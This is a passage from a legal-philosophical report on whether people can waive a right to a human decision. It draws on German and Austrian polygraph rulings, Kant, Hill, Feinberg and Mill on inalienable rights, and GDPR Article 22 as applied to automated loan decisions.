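The Constitutional Court later became more guarded. In October 1997 one of its chambers expressly left open what should happen if the accused consents. In 1998 another chamber declined to hear a complaint from a man whose request for a test the lower courts had refused. According to its reasons, most of which were printed in the legal journal STREIT (1998), he had to show that the constitution requires courts to admit the test, not merely that it permits them to, and he had not tried to. The chamber added that the courts would not have violated his rights merely by protecting his dignity more than necessary, and that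 their view was at least defensible. So even where the constitution permits a waiver, a person does not automatically have a constitutional right to make one.

### The change of December 1998

On 17 December 1998 the senate of the BGH that had decided the 1954 case reconsidered its position. The regional court in Mannheim had convicted a man of sexually abusing a child. It had refused his request for a polygraph test, partly on the ground that he must not become a mere object of the proceedings. The BGH heard four scientific experts and rejected this reason. It held that a voluntary test violates neither the accused's dignity nor the ban on improper questioning, whether the court uses the result only in his favour or also against him.

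The judges no longer believed that the machine gave insight into the soul. Experts had told them that there is no known clear link between particular mental states and particular bodily reactions, so the machine could not reveal whether anyone was lying. The judges also noted that courts already used psychological tests designed to draw information from the unconscious, which nobody thought violated dignity. In their view, the wires and sensors did not turn the accused into an object either, since the test produces usable results only if he cooperates honestly.

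Their argument about consent went further. They said that the guarantee of dignity exists to protect people, and that dignity includes the freedom to decide for oneself and take responsibility for one's own fate. They found no justification for "protection" that denies the test to a defendant who hopes to clear himself, against his will and his interests. Unlike the peep-show judges, the BGH treated a person's own choice as part of what dignity protects.

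It is unclear how much the argument about consent mattered by itself, because the judges described the lack of a link between mental states and bodily reactions as decisively important. Matz infers that a device which did give an insight into the soul would reopen the question of dignity. Putzke fears that a future court might call the polygraph harmless to dignity while it is unreliable but degrading once it is proven to work, a position he would dismiss. Putzke has the stronger argument, because the freedom to clear one's name is worth more with an accurate test than with a useless one. But the BGH has never had to apply its argument to a machine it considered reliable. Matz noted that its ruling also conflicted with the Constitutional Court's 1981 ruling, which that court had not revisited.

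The defendant still lost because the BGH found the polygraph "wholly unsuitable" as evidence, a ground on which German courts may reject it. The court reasoned that an innocent man may fear conviction as much as a guilty one and react just as strongly to questions about the crime. The guilty knowledge test is useless by the time of the trial because the accused has already heard the details.

Studies had reported accuracy of roughly 70 to 90 per cent, but most used mock crimes, and the judges thought the studies of real cases were biased. In one Canadian study, the police had tested suspects in 402 cases, and the researchers could check the result in only 89. They checked all 52 "guilty" results among these against confessions, and physical evidence confirmed only one of those confessions. A guilty suspect who passed the test would rarely confess afterwards, so most such errors never entered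 the statistics.

The defendant's consent could not overcome this objection, although it had overcome the one from dignity. The BGH did not explain the difference, but it makes sense given to whom the state owes each duty. The state owes respect for the defendant's inner life to him, so he can release it from that duty. It owes sound evidence to others as well. Vieten explains that German criminal courts must investigate the facts on their own initiative, because punishment presupposes individual guilt. The child and the public also have an interest in the right verdict, and the defendant cannot waive it for them.

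This reasoning does not fully apply to the bank. If a loan applicant accepts an error-prone system and is wrongly refused, she bears most of the loss, so the system's unreliability is a weaker reason to forbid her choice.

An objection based on reliability can also weaken as the evidence improves. In 2010 the BGH confirmed its position in a paragraph of six sentences, without hearing new experts. Putzke reports that specialists who met that month agreed that the test did better than chance, but disagreed about whether an innocent person's probability of clearing himself was 95, 77 or only 60 per cent. Some lower courts have admitted polygraph tests despite the BGH's position. The local court in Bautzen, in Saxony, did so in a rape case in 2013 and an abuse case in 2016. According to Floren, its conditions included that the test be voluntary and that the result count only in the defendant's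 favour. A family court in Schwäbisch Hall admitted voluntary tests in 2021 and 2022.

### Austria's continued refusal

Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (OGH), has not followed the German change. The defendant in OGH (1966) had been convicted of fraud and embezzlement, and wanted a polygraph to show that he had always meant to repay his lenders. He called the objection about mechanisation anachronistic. The court replied that the test was incompatible with a fair trial even with his consent. In OGH (1977), the court adopted the reasoning of the 1954 German ruling and grouped the polygraph with hypnosis, narcosis and other methods that switch off free will.

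The OGH repeated its rule in April 1999, four months after the German judges abandoned theirs, and extended it to witnesses in 2018. It cited the 1977 decision again in January 2020.

The comparison with hypnosis is doubtful because, as the BGH pointed out in 1998, hypnosis works by eliminating the subject's will, while a polygraph leaves him able to stop cooperating. Matz reports another argument from Austrian scholars, who say that the accused's right not to assist the investigation is so important that the ban must apply even when he volunteers. But the accused may give up his silence and testify, even if this helps to convict him. The importance of a right is a reason to make sure that he gives it up freely, but it does not by itself show that he cannot give it up.

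### When refusing looks like guilt

A stronger argument for a ban is that it protects defendants who do not want the test. If courts admitted the test, many innocent defendants would ask for it and many guilty ones would avoid it, so a judge might suspect anyone who had not asked. Each defendant who volunteered would make it a little harder for the next one to decline. This argument does not imply that the test degrades anybody who wants it.

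The BGH held that such pressure does not amount to unlawful compulsion. It said that a court may not count a refusal against the accused, just as it may not count his decision to remain silent against him. This rule is sensible, but it does not remove the pressure, because a refusal may still influence a judge who leaves it out of the written reasons for a conviction.

The pressure also depends on how accurate the test is. Refusal reveals little if innocent people often fail, because an innocent person then has an obvious reason to refuse, but it reveals more if they almost always pass. The BGH could deal with this more easily because it was excluding the test anyway. The Bautzen condition that the results may only help the defendant inadvertently adds to the pressure, because someone who risks nothing by taking the test has fewer innocent reasons to decline it.

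Putzke rejects the argument that the interests of other defendants justify withholding exonerating evidence from someone who wants to use it. He is probably right about criminal courts, since the judge has a legal duty to ignore a defendant's refusal to take the test and a higher court can review the judgment. The argument is more serious where nobody checks what is inferred from a refusal. Matz imagines employers using polygraphs to ask female applicants about pregnancy, a question that German law lets them answer untruthfully. Women who refused the test might not get the job. Similarly, a bank could come to assume that customers who insist on a loan officer have something to hide, an effect related to what economists call unravelling. Anyone who wants to permit waivers therefore also needs an enforceable rule against penalising people who decline.

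### A machine that advises a judge

The comparison with automated decisions is limited because a polygraph supplies evidence and a human judge still decides the case. The defendant in Mannheim wanted to give the judges more evidence, whereas a loan applicant who accepts an instant automated decision gets no human judgment, at least at first. The 1998 ruling therefore supports her against the objection that a machine is measuring her, but the BGH did not consider whether she may let the machine decide.

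The judges did object when they thought the machine might displace them. In 1998 they complained that they would have to accept the examiner's conclusions without being able to check them, and so could not reach their own decision and take final responsibility for it. An English court had said in 1986 that mechanical, chemical or hypnotic tests of credibility would "usurp the functions of a trial judge", whether or not they were reliable. Putzke replies that a judge need only know that a method is reliable, not every reason why, and can still weigh its result against the other evidence. In practice judges may do little weighing. Gerhold cites research suggesting that courts follow the experts they appoint to assess credibility in more than 95 per cent of cases.

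These objections concern the duties of judges, and a bank has no comparable duty to decide for itself unless the law gives it one. A border experiment that Gerhold describes is more like the loan. From November 2018 to August 2019, an EU-funded project had software question travellers at four crossings in Greece, Latvia and Hungary and look for signs of lying. Travellers it classed as harmless could enter without further contact with an officer. Officers checked everyone else, so only a human could turn a traveller away.

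## The argument that the right cannot be given up, premise by premise

The rulings on dwarf throwing and lie detectors contain the parts of a general argument that nobody can give up the right to a human decision, though no court put them together. The argument has three steps:

1. To let a machine decide certain matters about a person is to fail to treat her as her dignity requires.
2. The duty to treat her as her dignity requires does not depend on her will.
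3. So her agreement cannot release whoever makes the decision.

If the argument is sound, a bank that lets a machine decide on a loan wrongs the applicant even if she asked it to and paid a lower fee as a result.

Some people accept the first premise without going on to the second. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), a proposal for a new social contract about data, lists credit approval, healthcare, employment and criminal justice among the fields that "should not be left entirely to automated systems". It also rejects "coercive" bargains that force people to surrender dignity or privacy for access to basic services. But an applicant who chooses an automated decision over waiting three days for a loan officer is hardly being coerced. The proposal also objects to companies inferring sensitive facts about people without their consent, which suggests that consent would make the inference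 acceptable. Anyone who defends a non-waivable right has to take a stronger position than the proposal does.

### How consent can change what an act is

A surgeon who opens a patient's abdomen makes much the same cut as an attacker with a knife, but the patient's consent makes it an operation rather than a wounding. The surgeon has therefore done her no wrong that her consent needs to excuse. In the same way, a man who drives off in his neighbour's car is a borrower rather than a thief if the neighbour agreed. If automated decisions work like this, premise 1 is false when an applicant has asked a bank for one, because the bank has done what she wanted and has not failed to respect her.

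A defender of the premise can answer that consent does not make every act acceptable. A surgeon who removed a healthy kidney for his own amusement would have done something terrible even if the patient had signed a form. Surgery needs both the patient's signature and a purpose she shares. This is a good answer, but the applicant has a purpose too, since she wants to get the money this week and pay a lower fee. The defender therefore has to find something in the machine's decision that is bad for her whatever her reasons are.

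One possibility is that an automated decision expresses contempt. In his lecture *Respect for Humanity*, the American philosopher Thomas Hill contrasts furious argument with cold silence. Someone who argues with you still treats you as "one of us", a person he can reach, while silent contempt ends the conversation. An automated refusal is closer to the silence. If a bank gave its rich customers a loan officer and its poor ones a web form, the poor ones could reasonably conclude that it did not think them worth an officer's time. But they could conclude this only because the bank chose for them. A woman who asks her friends to text her instead of ringing has no reason to feel snubbed when they do.

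Another possibility is that the machine ignores what is particular about her. Cen and Raghavan (2022) develop this complaint in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. Designers usually train and test such systems for average performance, so a system can be accurate overall and still be wrong about people who, through no fault of their own, do not fit its rule. Cen and Raghavan propose that when a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception and inflict the harm only if sufficiently confident that she is not. One of their precedents is *Woodson v. North Carolina*, the 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the offender's character and record before imposing death.

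Cen and Raghavan base their proposal on "dignity as recognition", which requires respect for each individual's uniqueness. They ask how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its predictions about her are and how much harm it could do. They do not conclude that nobody should use data-driven rules, so their proposal does not give the defender of the argument what he needs. A system that measured its own uncertainty and made no decision in doubtful cases might do better on these points than a loan officer with a formula. The definition of recognition they quote also covers people's "life choices", which include the applicant's choice to use the machine.

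Human decisions can be undignified too. Huq points out that a welfare claimant may have to watch a powerful stranger discuss her failings and rank her in a few minutes, and that the stranger may dislike her. He thinks an impersonal machine might often respect her dignity better. He offers this as a plausible guess, without a survey of claimants, so it does not prove that machines are more dignified in general, but it makes premise 1 hard to believe as a claim about everybody.

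The premise refers only to "certain matters", so its defender can narrow it to criminal verdicts, where it is more plausible than it is for credit. To convict somebody of a crime is to condemn her, and it is doubtful whether a machine can condemn anyone, because condemnation expresses a judgment that somebody holds. A bank that refuses a loan estimates that the applicant may not repay, without condemning her.

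### Kant, Hill and duties that her will cannot cancel

Premise 2 could mean that the duty arises whether or not she asks for it, or that the duty continues whatever she says. Almost every moral duty fits the first description. A man has a duty not to punch his neighbour, who never had to ask for it, yet the neighbour can release him from it by agreeing to a boxing match. The neighbour can waive this right just as a person can waive the right to have a promise kept, which is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a waivable right, although only the right to have a promise kept comes from an agreement. So on the first reading the premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. On the second reading the conclusion follows, but the premise is nearly the same claim as the conclusion, so the argument's defender needs an independent reason to believe it.

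Many defenders would look for that reason in Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while whatever is above all price has a dignity. In a later passage that Cen and Raghavan quote, he describes dignity as "an absolute inner worth" by which a person "exacts respect for himself from all other rational beings". Nobody can exchange or lose this worth. An applicant who accepts a discount might then seem to be selling something that has no price.

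But if she cannot lose her dignity, she still has all of it after she ticks the box. She has given up an interview with a loan officer in return for the discount. Kant's remark rules out treating a person as something with a price, but it leaves open whether respect for her includes an interview, which was the question in premise 1. Kant also tied dignity closely to autonomy. Cen and Raghavan cite a legal reading of this kind of dignity that favours the waiver, because it holds that the state respects dignity best by letting a person "pursue his own ends in his own way".

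The defender can also draw on Kant, who believed that people have duties to themselves. He saw that such duties look as if they can be cancelled at will, since the person to whom a duty is owed can normally release the other from it. His solution was to distinguish the human being with her wishes and inclinations from the rational being whose humanity places her under obligation. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he warned against letting others trample on one's rights with impunity. On the same page he warned against taking on debts for which one cannot give full security, so the applicant may already have breached a duty to herself by seeking credit.

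Feinberg found duties to oneself hard to make sense of. If a suicide violates his own right to life, he asked, does he have a grievance against himself? Even Aquinas, who thought suicide a sin, agreed with Aristotle that nobody can do himself an injustice. He thought suicide was a sin because it violates the rights of God and of the community, and the charity that a person should have towards himself. The puzzle disappears if the duty is owed to other people, as when a parent has a duty to her children to stay alive, but then her own dignity is no longer the reason for the duty.

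If Kant was right that people have duties to themselves, the applicant may have done wrong by selling her interview for too little, but that does not mean the bank has wronged her. Similarly, someone who neglects her talents breaches one of these duties, but an employer who gives her the undemanding job she applied for does her no injustice. Kant also held that people cannot rightfully force others to fulfil duties of virtue, which include the duty not to be servile. The second premise requires a duty on the bank's part, so the applicant's duties to herself do not support it.

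Hill (1991), in *Servility and self-respect*, tries to explain what is wrong with servility without claiming that people violate their own rights, a claim he agrees sounds absurd. He starts from characters such as the "Uncle Tom" and the submissive housewife, who seem morally defective in some way. Yet if they sacrifice only their own interests, it is unclear what right anyone else has to complain. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, restates his diagnosis that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights, either because they do not know they are anyone's equals or because they value that status too little.

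Of two applicants who tick the same box, one might need the money by Friday, while the other might feel that a loan officer's time is for better people than she is. On Hill's account only the second is servile, and her fault lies in her opinion of herself, which she had before the bank offered her anything. A law requiring both to see an officer would inconvenience the first and might do nothing for the second. Hill's argument gives the bank a reason to make sure customers know they are entitled to a human decision, and to avoid suggesting that those who ask for one are a nuisance, but not a reason to refuse a customer who knows this and still wants the machine to decide.

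A will theorist would reply that if nothing the applicant says can end the bank's duty, she has no right to its performance. Feinberg's *The Nature and Value of Rights* gives this reply some support. It imagines Nowheresville, whose inhabitants are kind and conscientious but have no rights. They can hope for good treatment but cannot claim it as their due. Feinberg suggested that human dignity may simply be the recognisable capacity to assert claims. If so, a rule that prevents the applicant from deciding whether to claim removes part of what it is supposed to protect.

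The defender could accept this and say that the bank has a duty but she has no matching right. But then he could not say that the bank wrongs *her* when it does what she asked. Or he could turn to the interest theory and argue that a human decision is better for her than being able to choose, which exposes him to a charge of paternalism.

### Selling oneself into slavery and choosing a machine once

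The best-known example of an agreement that releases nobody is a contract to become a slave. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the law should not enforce such a contract, because the principle of freedom "cannot require that [a person] should be free not to be free" (quoted in Sneddon). He reasoned that we normally let people decide what to do with their own lives out of respect for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of leaving the choice to him.

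Mill's reasons depend on how much freedom the person loses, and an applicant who accepts one automated decision loses almost none. His remark that these reasons are "of far wider application" therefore gives little support to a ban on the instant loan decision. Mill also said that life constantly requires us to accept particular limits on our freedom, and that people who are bound to one another in matters affecting no third party should be able to release one another, which is close to a general defence of waiver. He doubted that any engagements, except those about money, should be irrevocable. That doubt would apply to a promise never again to ask any bank for a human decision, even if the loan itself is about money.

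According to Sneddon, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin agreed with the spirit of Mill's argument and drew from it the principle that paternalism is justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person herself. On this principle, the law could refuse to let the applicant sign away all her future choices between a human and a machine, because she would keep more freedom. But it could not stop her from choosing the machine today, because that would only reduce her options.

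Some philosophers would enforce even a contract to become a slave. Robert Nozick asked whether a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery and answered, "I believe that it would." *Inalienable rights and contracts* (2012) quotes him to disagree, but credits him with following the logic of free contract to its end. According to the essay, few other philosophers accept his conclusion, yet they lack a theory that rules it out. Kant did have such a theory, since he thought that a contract of slavery cancels itself because only a person can be a party to a contract and the slave would cease to count as one. This explains why slavery is special, but it does not apply to a loan applicant who accepts an instant decision, because she is still a person and can take the bank to court.

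Feinberg distinguishes three positions on the right to life, and each has a counterpart for the right to a human decision. The paternalist thinks the right is also a duty, and that anyone who wants to waive it must not know what is good for her. The extreme antipaternalist would let a person give up any right, including the right to choose again, provided she is fully informed, has thought it over and is under no pressure. The American founders' view falls between these two and holds that a person can waive an inalienable right. Feinberg explains that "to waive the right is to exercise that discretion" which the right secures.

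The founders' position is a serious problem for the third step of the argument, because proving that the right is inalienable does not prove that the applicant cannot release the bank today. Samuel Adams, whom Feinberg quotes, put the founders' reason for inalienability in religious terms, saying that freedom is a gift from God and that man has no power to alienate it. Feinberg thought it peculiar to speak of a gift that one cannot decline, give away or return. Even on Adams's terms, a person may surely choose not to use the gift for a time.

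The American philosopher Terrance McConnell has defended a stronger notion of inalienability. In a 1984 article, he criticised Feinberg's analysis and contrasted inalienable rights with forfeitable and absolute ones. In a later book that applies the idea to medicine and law (McConnell 2000), he says that inalienable rights limit the people who hold them, because even the holder's consent does not justify others in encroaching on those rights. In this report's terms, such rights are non-waivable. The third step is therefore true by definition of any right that is inalienable in McConnell's sense, and the remaining dispute is over which rights are.

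McConnell discusses the right of informed consent, which suggests an answer for automated decisions. A patient can agree to an operation or refuse it, and can choose again when the next one is proposed. But she plausibly cannot authorise the hospital to operate on her for the rest of her life without asking. The right protects her position as the person who has to be asked, and she keeps that position however often she says yes. The applicant's power to reclaim a human decision has the same structure. She can accept an automated decision today when the bank asks her, but if she gave up the power permanently, the bank would no longer need to ask.

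Arthur Kuflik based a similar limit on responsibility. In *The Inalienability of Autonomy* (1984), he argued that nobody can validly bind herself to follow another's moral judgment whatever it turns out to be, since she remains responsible for what she then does. In *Computers in Control* (1999), he applied the idea to machines, arguing that people may reasonably defer to a computer that is better than they are at a task, but cannot reasonably give up background oversight. They must check from time to time that it still does what they authorised it to do, and be prepared to revoke its authority. This applies most directly to the bank, which is handing over its own decisions, but it also gives the applicant a reason to keep some way out of a long arrangement.

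A person can keep the power to take back what she has waived even if she has to wait to use it. Feinberg imagines a man who locks himself in a room and throws away the key, after arranging for someone to bring food at nine every morning. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait twenty-three hours before he can tell anybody. Feinberg holds that the man has waived his liberty but kept his right to it, because he can get his liberty back. Similarly, the customer with the monthly credit limit keeps her power to reclaim even if she can't use it until the next reset.

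The remaining objection is paternalism. A law that overrides the applicant's choice because lawmakers think they know better than she does what is good for her is open to Feinberg's objection that mandatory rights demean adults. But Feinberg also described a way to restrict agreements without claiming to know better. We may never have good enough evidence that a person who sells himself into slavery is acting freely and with full understanding, because anyone in his right mind is so unlikely to do it. The state could therefore refuse to recognise any such sale, while admitting that a truly voluntary one would be valid.

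The strength of that argument depends on how strange the choice is. Many sensible people want a quick loan, so a request for an instant decision is not evidence that something has gone wrong. It is stranger for a customer to accept a term under which no human will ever decide anything about her, because she could get almost everything it offers by choosing the machine each time. If she signs it, the most likely explanation is that she did not read it.

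### What each ground for a human decision supports

People commonly want human decisions for five reasons: accuracy, being heard, being told why a decision was made, recognition by another person, and having someone to hold responsible. These reasons do not all support the same right, but the three-step argument treats dignity as a single thing.

Accuracy is a weak reason for having a person decide first. Huq concludes from the available evidence that, on tasks either can do, a machine-learning system will often make fewer mistakes overall than a person, and that people who override such systems tend to make the results worse. One study he cites found that probation officers made results worse when they adjusted a risk assessment tool's scores. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply and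 in some places almost doubled. Where a machine makes fewer mistakes, accuracy gives a loan applicant no reason to want a loan officer to decide first.

Accuracy is a better reason for a later review. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that undeserving claimants would ask for reviews too, that wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and that reviewers cannot easily tell an honest claimant from a dishonest one. These are arguments against granting everyone a review. They also imply that a person who declines a review harms nobody, so if the law does grant her one for the sake of accuracy, she should be able to decline it. She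 can decide much better after she has seen the result, because before then she doesn't know whether the system has confused her with somebody else.

Being heard matters to many people even if it does not change the outcome. Huq cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others which found that people comply with the law more readily when officials have listened to them, though later work has questioned the evidence. Huq doubts that the interest in being heard is strong enough to justify a right. A hearing is an opportunity to speak, and someone who has nothing to say loses little by giving it up. The right to be heard can therefore be waived almost by its nature, for the first decision as well as for the review. A blanket waiver made in advance is more doubtful, because nobody knows what she will need to explain in ten years. A customer who has since divorced or recovered from an illness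 may have a lot to say about her old repayment record.

Satisfying a person's wish for reasons does not require a human. Huq quotes the view that giving reasons shows respect for a person and opens a conversation with her. But he notes that officials make many decisions without explaining them, including street stops and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. He also argues that the designers of a system build their reasons into it beforehand, and that another program may explain its results better than a human reviewer could. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her needs a true explanation that she can use. Hearing a loan officer read it aloud would not leave her better informed. She is also free not to read the explanation, though the bank may still need to have reasons for the sake of regulators and the public.

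Recognition by another person is different, because no machine can supply it and because it matters as much in the first decision as in any review. It is the only one of the five that could make a human first decision non-waivable, but only if premise 1 were true of people who prefer the machine, and in lending, at least, it does not seem to be. Imposing recognition is also odd, because a loan officer who has to interview a woman against her wishes gives her his attention but disregards what she has told the bank about how she wants to be treated. Huq suspects that the desire for a human decision-maker may be a habit, and that what seems dehumanising now will seem ordinary to our children. If he is right, people should be free to drop the habit at different times.

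Finally, people want someone to hold responsible. This gives the bank a duty that the applicant cannot cancel, because regulators and other customers also need somebody to answer for what the bank's system does. But a manager can answer for the system without deciding every application herself, as long as she has the authority to correct its decisions and to stop it if necessary. So the bank must keep someone who can review a decision, but an individual applicant can choose never to ask for a review.

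| Ground | First decision | Later review | Power to reclaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | No support where the machine makes fewer mistakes; otherwise waivable | Waivable, preferably after she has seen the result | A reason to keep it in a long arrangement, since the system or her circumstances may change |
| Being heard | Waivable | Waivable case by case; doubtful as a blanket waiver in advance | Non-waivable in a long arrangement, since she cannot foresee what she will need to say |
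| Receiving reasons | No support for a human | Supports an explanation, which a machine could give; she may ignore it | Little support |
| Recognition by another person | Waivable, unless a machine's decision degrades even those who ask for it | Waivable on the same condition | A reason to keep it, since she may come to mind the machine more than she expected |
| Someone to hold responsible | No support for a human in each case | The bank must keep a reviewer available; she need not use one | A reason to keep it, since somebody must be able to take over from the system |

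### The case for choosing the machine

Nothing in the table justifies making an applicant see a loan officer first if she does not want to, and for some applicants this would be more than an inconvenience. Suppose an applicant lives in a town with one bank, whose only loan officer turned down her brother last year after remarking on his accent. She would rather have an automated system assess her income and debts. If she could not waive the right to a human first decision, she would have to go to this loan officer, even though the right is meant to protect her dignity.

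The applicant does not need to prove that the system is fairer. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's later view that respect for autonomy means respect for a person's "unfettered voluntary choice" except where other people need protection from him. The essay adds that a sovereign person may waive almost any of the rights that make up his autonomy. People choose their doctors on weak impressions, and nobody proposes to assign them doctors instead. If the applicant has read the terms and prefers the machine, lawmakers who override her choice have to claim that they understand her interests better than she does.

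Her preference may also be well founded. Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people regularly choose a human over a machine that performs better, and that this bias harms them. In several studies, patients preferred a human provider even when they knew the machine was more effective, and some were willing to pay more for the human. The bias may most harm people whom human experts serve badly. Woods cites a study in which an algorithm reading X-rays of patients from underserved groups found disease that doctors had missed, and he attributes the doctors' errors to implicit bias. He accepts that badly designed systems can make discrimination worse, and asks only that we compare machines with the people they would replace.

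In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Cary Coglianese expects that calls for a right to a human decision may eventually give way, at least in some areas, to calls for a right to a decision by a machine. He points out that eBay offers a fully automated way to settle disputes, and that customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Some people who apply to government agencies, by contrast, wait years for a human decision.

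The applicant has a serious reason to hesitate before waiving the right. A prejudiced loan officer can refuse her only at his own bank, and she may find a more sympathetic one elsewhere. But if all the banks use the same scoring system and it misjudges her, they will all refuse her. Cen and Raghavan point out that human employers make varied mistakes, so a CV that puts off one may appeal to another, while a popular algorithm can overlook the same candidate repeatedly. An applicant with an unusual history would be wise to keep her right to a review, but she can follow that advice and still be free to waive the right.

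In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) proposes a legal right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, wherever it outperforms people. She objects that lawmakers judge AI by its failures in absolute terms when they should compare it with human decision-makers. The comparison would cover performance, access, opacity, detection of failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. She argues that people rarely make such comparisons fairly on their own because they tend to favour whatever is already in place and to overestimate their own abilities.

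Lobel's most persuasive example comes from aviation. International rules let aircraft fly as close as a thousand feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Passengers accept this, although the rule takes the controls away from a human when the risk is higher. She sees similar grounds for requiring automation in public administration and in correcting unequal pay, and thinks the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention altogether.

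A right to demand a decision by machine gives the applicant another option, and it is compatible with a waivable right to a human decision because she chooses under both. A duty to use the machine, however, could take the loan officer away from someone who wants him. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and she regards such preferences as irrational fears that the law should help to correct. Feinberg's paternalist would say the same of people who prefer the machine. Compulsion is easy to justify in aviation, because a pilot who insisted on flying by hand would endanger everyone in both aircraft. A borrower who insists on a loan officer mostly risks a worse decision about her own loan, and if she knows that, the argument from autonomy protects her as much as it protects the woman who wants to avoid him.

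Lobel also argues against a general right to know that AI has made a decision, saying that disclosure can encourage unjustified distrust. This conflicts with the case for letting people choose, because an applicant can release the bank from its duty to provide a human decision-maker only if she knows that a machine will decide instead.

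## What consent gives up under European data protection law

European Union law lets the loan applicant choose an automated decision, but it limits what she gives up by doing so. Article 22 of the GDPR gives her the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision, so the rule clearly covers a refusal by the bank's system.

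### Article 22 applied to the loan

The rule has three exceptions. The bank may leave the decision to its system if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if she gives explicit consent. Where a law authorises the decision, the bank can do this whether or not she agrees. *When can we carry out this type of processing?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, that predates the 2025 reform, gives the example of a financial firm that has to detect crime and automatically compares credit files, bank accounts and land records to find possible fraud.

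A bank that relies on the contract or on her consent must provide safeguards. *Chapter 3 · Rights of the Data Subject*, the part of the GDPR that contains Article 22, requires the bank to at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. By consenting, she therefore gives up having a human make the first decision but keeps the right to a later human review. She can also reclaim what she gave up, because the GDPR lets people withdraw their consent at any time.

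| The bank relies on | Must she agree to the machine? | Human first decision | Later review | Power to reclaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit consent | Yes | Given up until she withdraws | Kept | Kept |
| Necessity for a contract | No, she only has to ask for the loan | Lost | Kept | None |
| An authorising law | No | Lost | Depends on that law | Depends on that law |

The article's wording therefore gives someone who agrees to an automated decision a firmer guarantee of human review than it gives someone subjected to such a decision by statute. The preamble narrows this difference by recommending human intervention in every case.

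A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. If the bank's system uses payments to a cancer clinic on the applicant's account statements, the contract exception is not enough. The bank needs suitable safeguards and either her explicit consent to the use of that data or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent therefore matters more for sensitive data, because the bank has fewer alternatives.

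The GDPR also allows the EU or a member state to provide that a person's consent cannot lift the ban on processing her sensitive data. The EU's parallel rules for police forces go further and contain no consent exception for automated decisions. European lawmakers evidently knew how to prevent people from waiving a protection, but chose not to do so for the first decision on a loan.

### How consent entered the law

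The French law of 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that involved assessing human behaviour solely on automated processing. Rijo describes how the EU generalised this idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which covered decisions based on an automated evaluation of personal characteristics, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The article had two exceptions, for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, but none for consent.

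People could still waive the right in some countries. The Directive required member states to grant everyone a right not to be subject to such decisions, but left them some freedom over how. If a country granted a right to object, an applicant who didn't object got an automated decision, but if it enacted a ban, her agreement alone didn't allow the bank to make one. The difference was small for loans even then, because the contract exception applied as long as the bank either granted her request or had suitable safeguards, such as a way for her to give her point of view.

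The European Commission added consent to the list of exceptions in its 2012 proposal for the GDPR. The final text of 2016 requires the consent to be explicit. It also limits the contract exception to decisions necessary for the contract, where the Directive had covered any decision taken in the course of entering into one. Unlike the Directive, it includes human intervention in the minimum safeguards.

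Article 22 therefore protects people better on paper than Article 15 did, but its effect in practice depends largely on the consent exception. Somebody who badly needs a loan will tick most boxes required to get it. If regulators accepted every tick as consent, banks could avoid the stronger rule through an exception in the same article.

### A right to invoke, or a prohibition

Lawyers have disagreed about what Article 22 requires of a bank when an applicant has not objected. On one reading, it gives her a right that she must invoke, so the bank may run its automated system on everyone, provided it can switch to a human when a customer objects and no exception applies. On the other reading, Article 22 prohibits the bank from using the system on anyone unless an exception applies.

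On the first reading, the customer has to invoke Article 22. In Hohfeld's terms, she has no claim to a human decision at the outset, only a power to create one by objecting. A bank can therefore treat all the customers who have never heard of Article 22 as if they had waived it. On the second reading, Article 22 is a prohibition, so she has the claim from the start, along with a power to release the bank. Not using the right is then different from waiving it, because a customer who says nothing has not given explicit consent.

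The wording favours the first reading. Article 22 uses the word "right" and is in the same chapter as the rights of access and erasure, which people exercise by asking. The legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* concedes both points but still reads the article as a comprehensive prohibition with an exhaustive list of exceptions. The strongest practical argument for a prohibition is that people often can't object because they don't know that a machine has decided about them.

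The consent exception also supports reading the rule as a prohibition. If a bank could make automated decisions until somebody objected, it would rarely need anyone's consent. On the other reading, consent could still serve to stop the applicant from objecting later, but only until she withdrew it, which she can do at any time.

Regulators have taken the stricter view. The Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, read the article as a prohibition in its 2017 guidelines, which its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed in May 2018. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the same approach in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, where it tells the public that such processing is allowed "only" with express consent, for a contract or under a law.

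In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice said on 7 December 2023 that Article 22 of the GDPR lays down a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the bureau would not owe her one and the lender would not have one to give.

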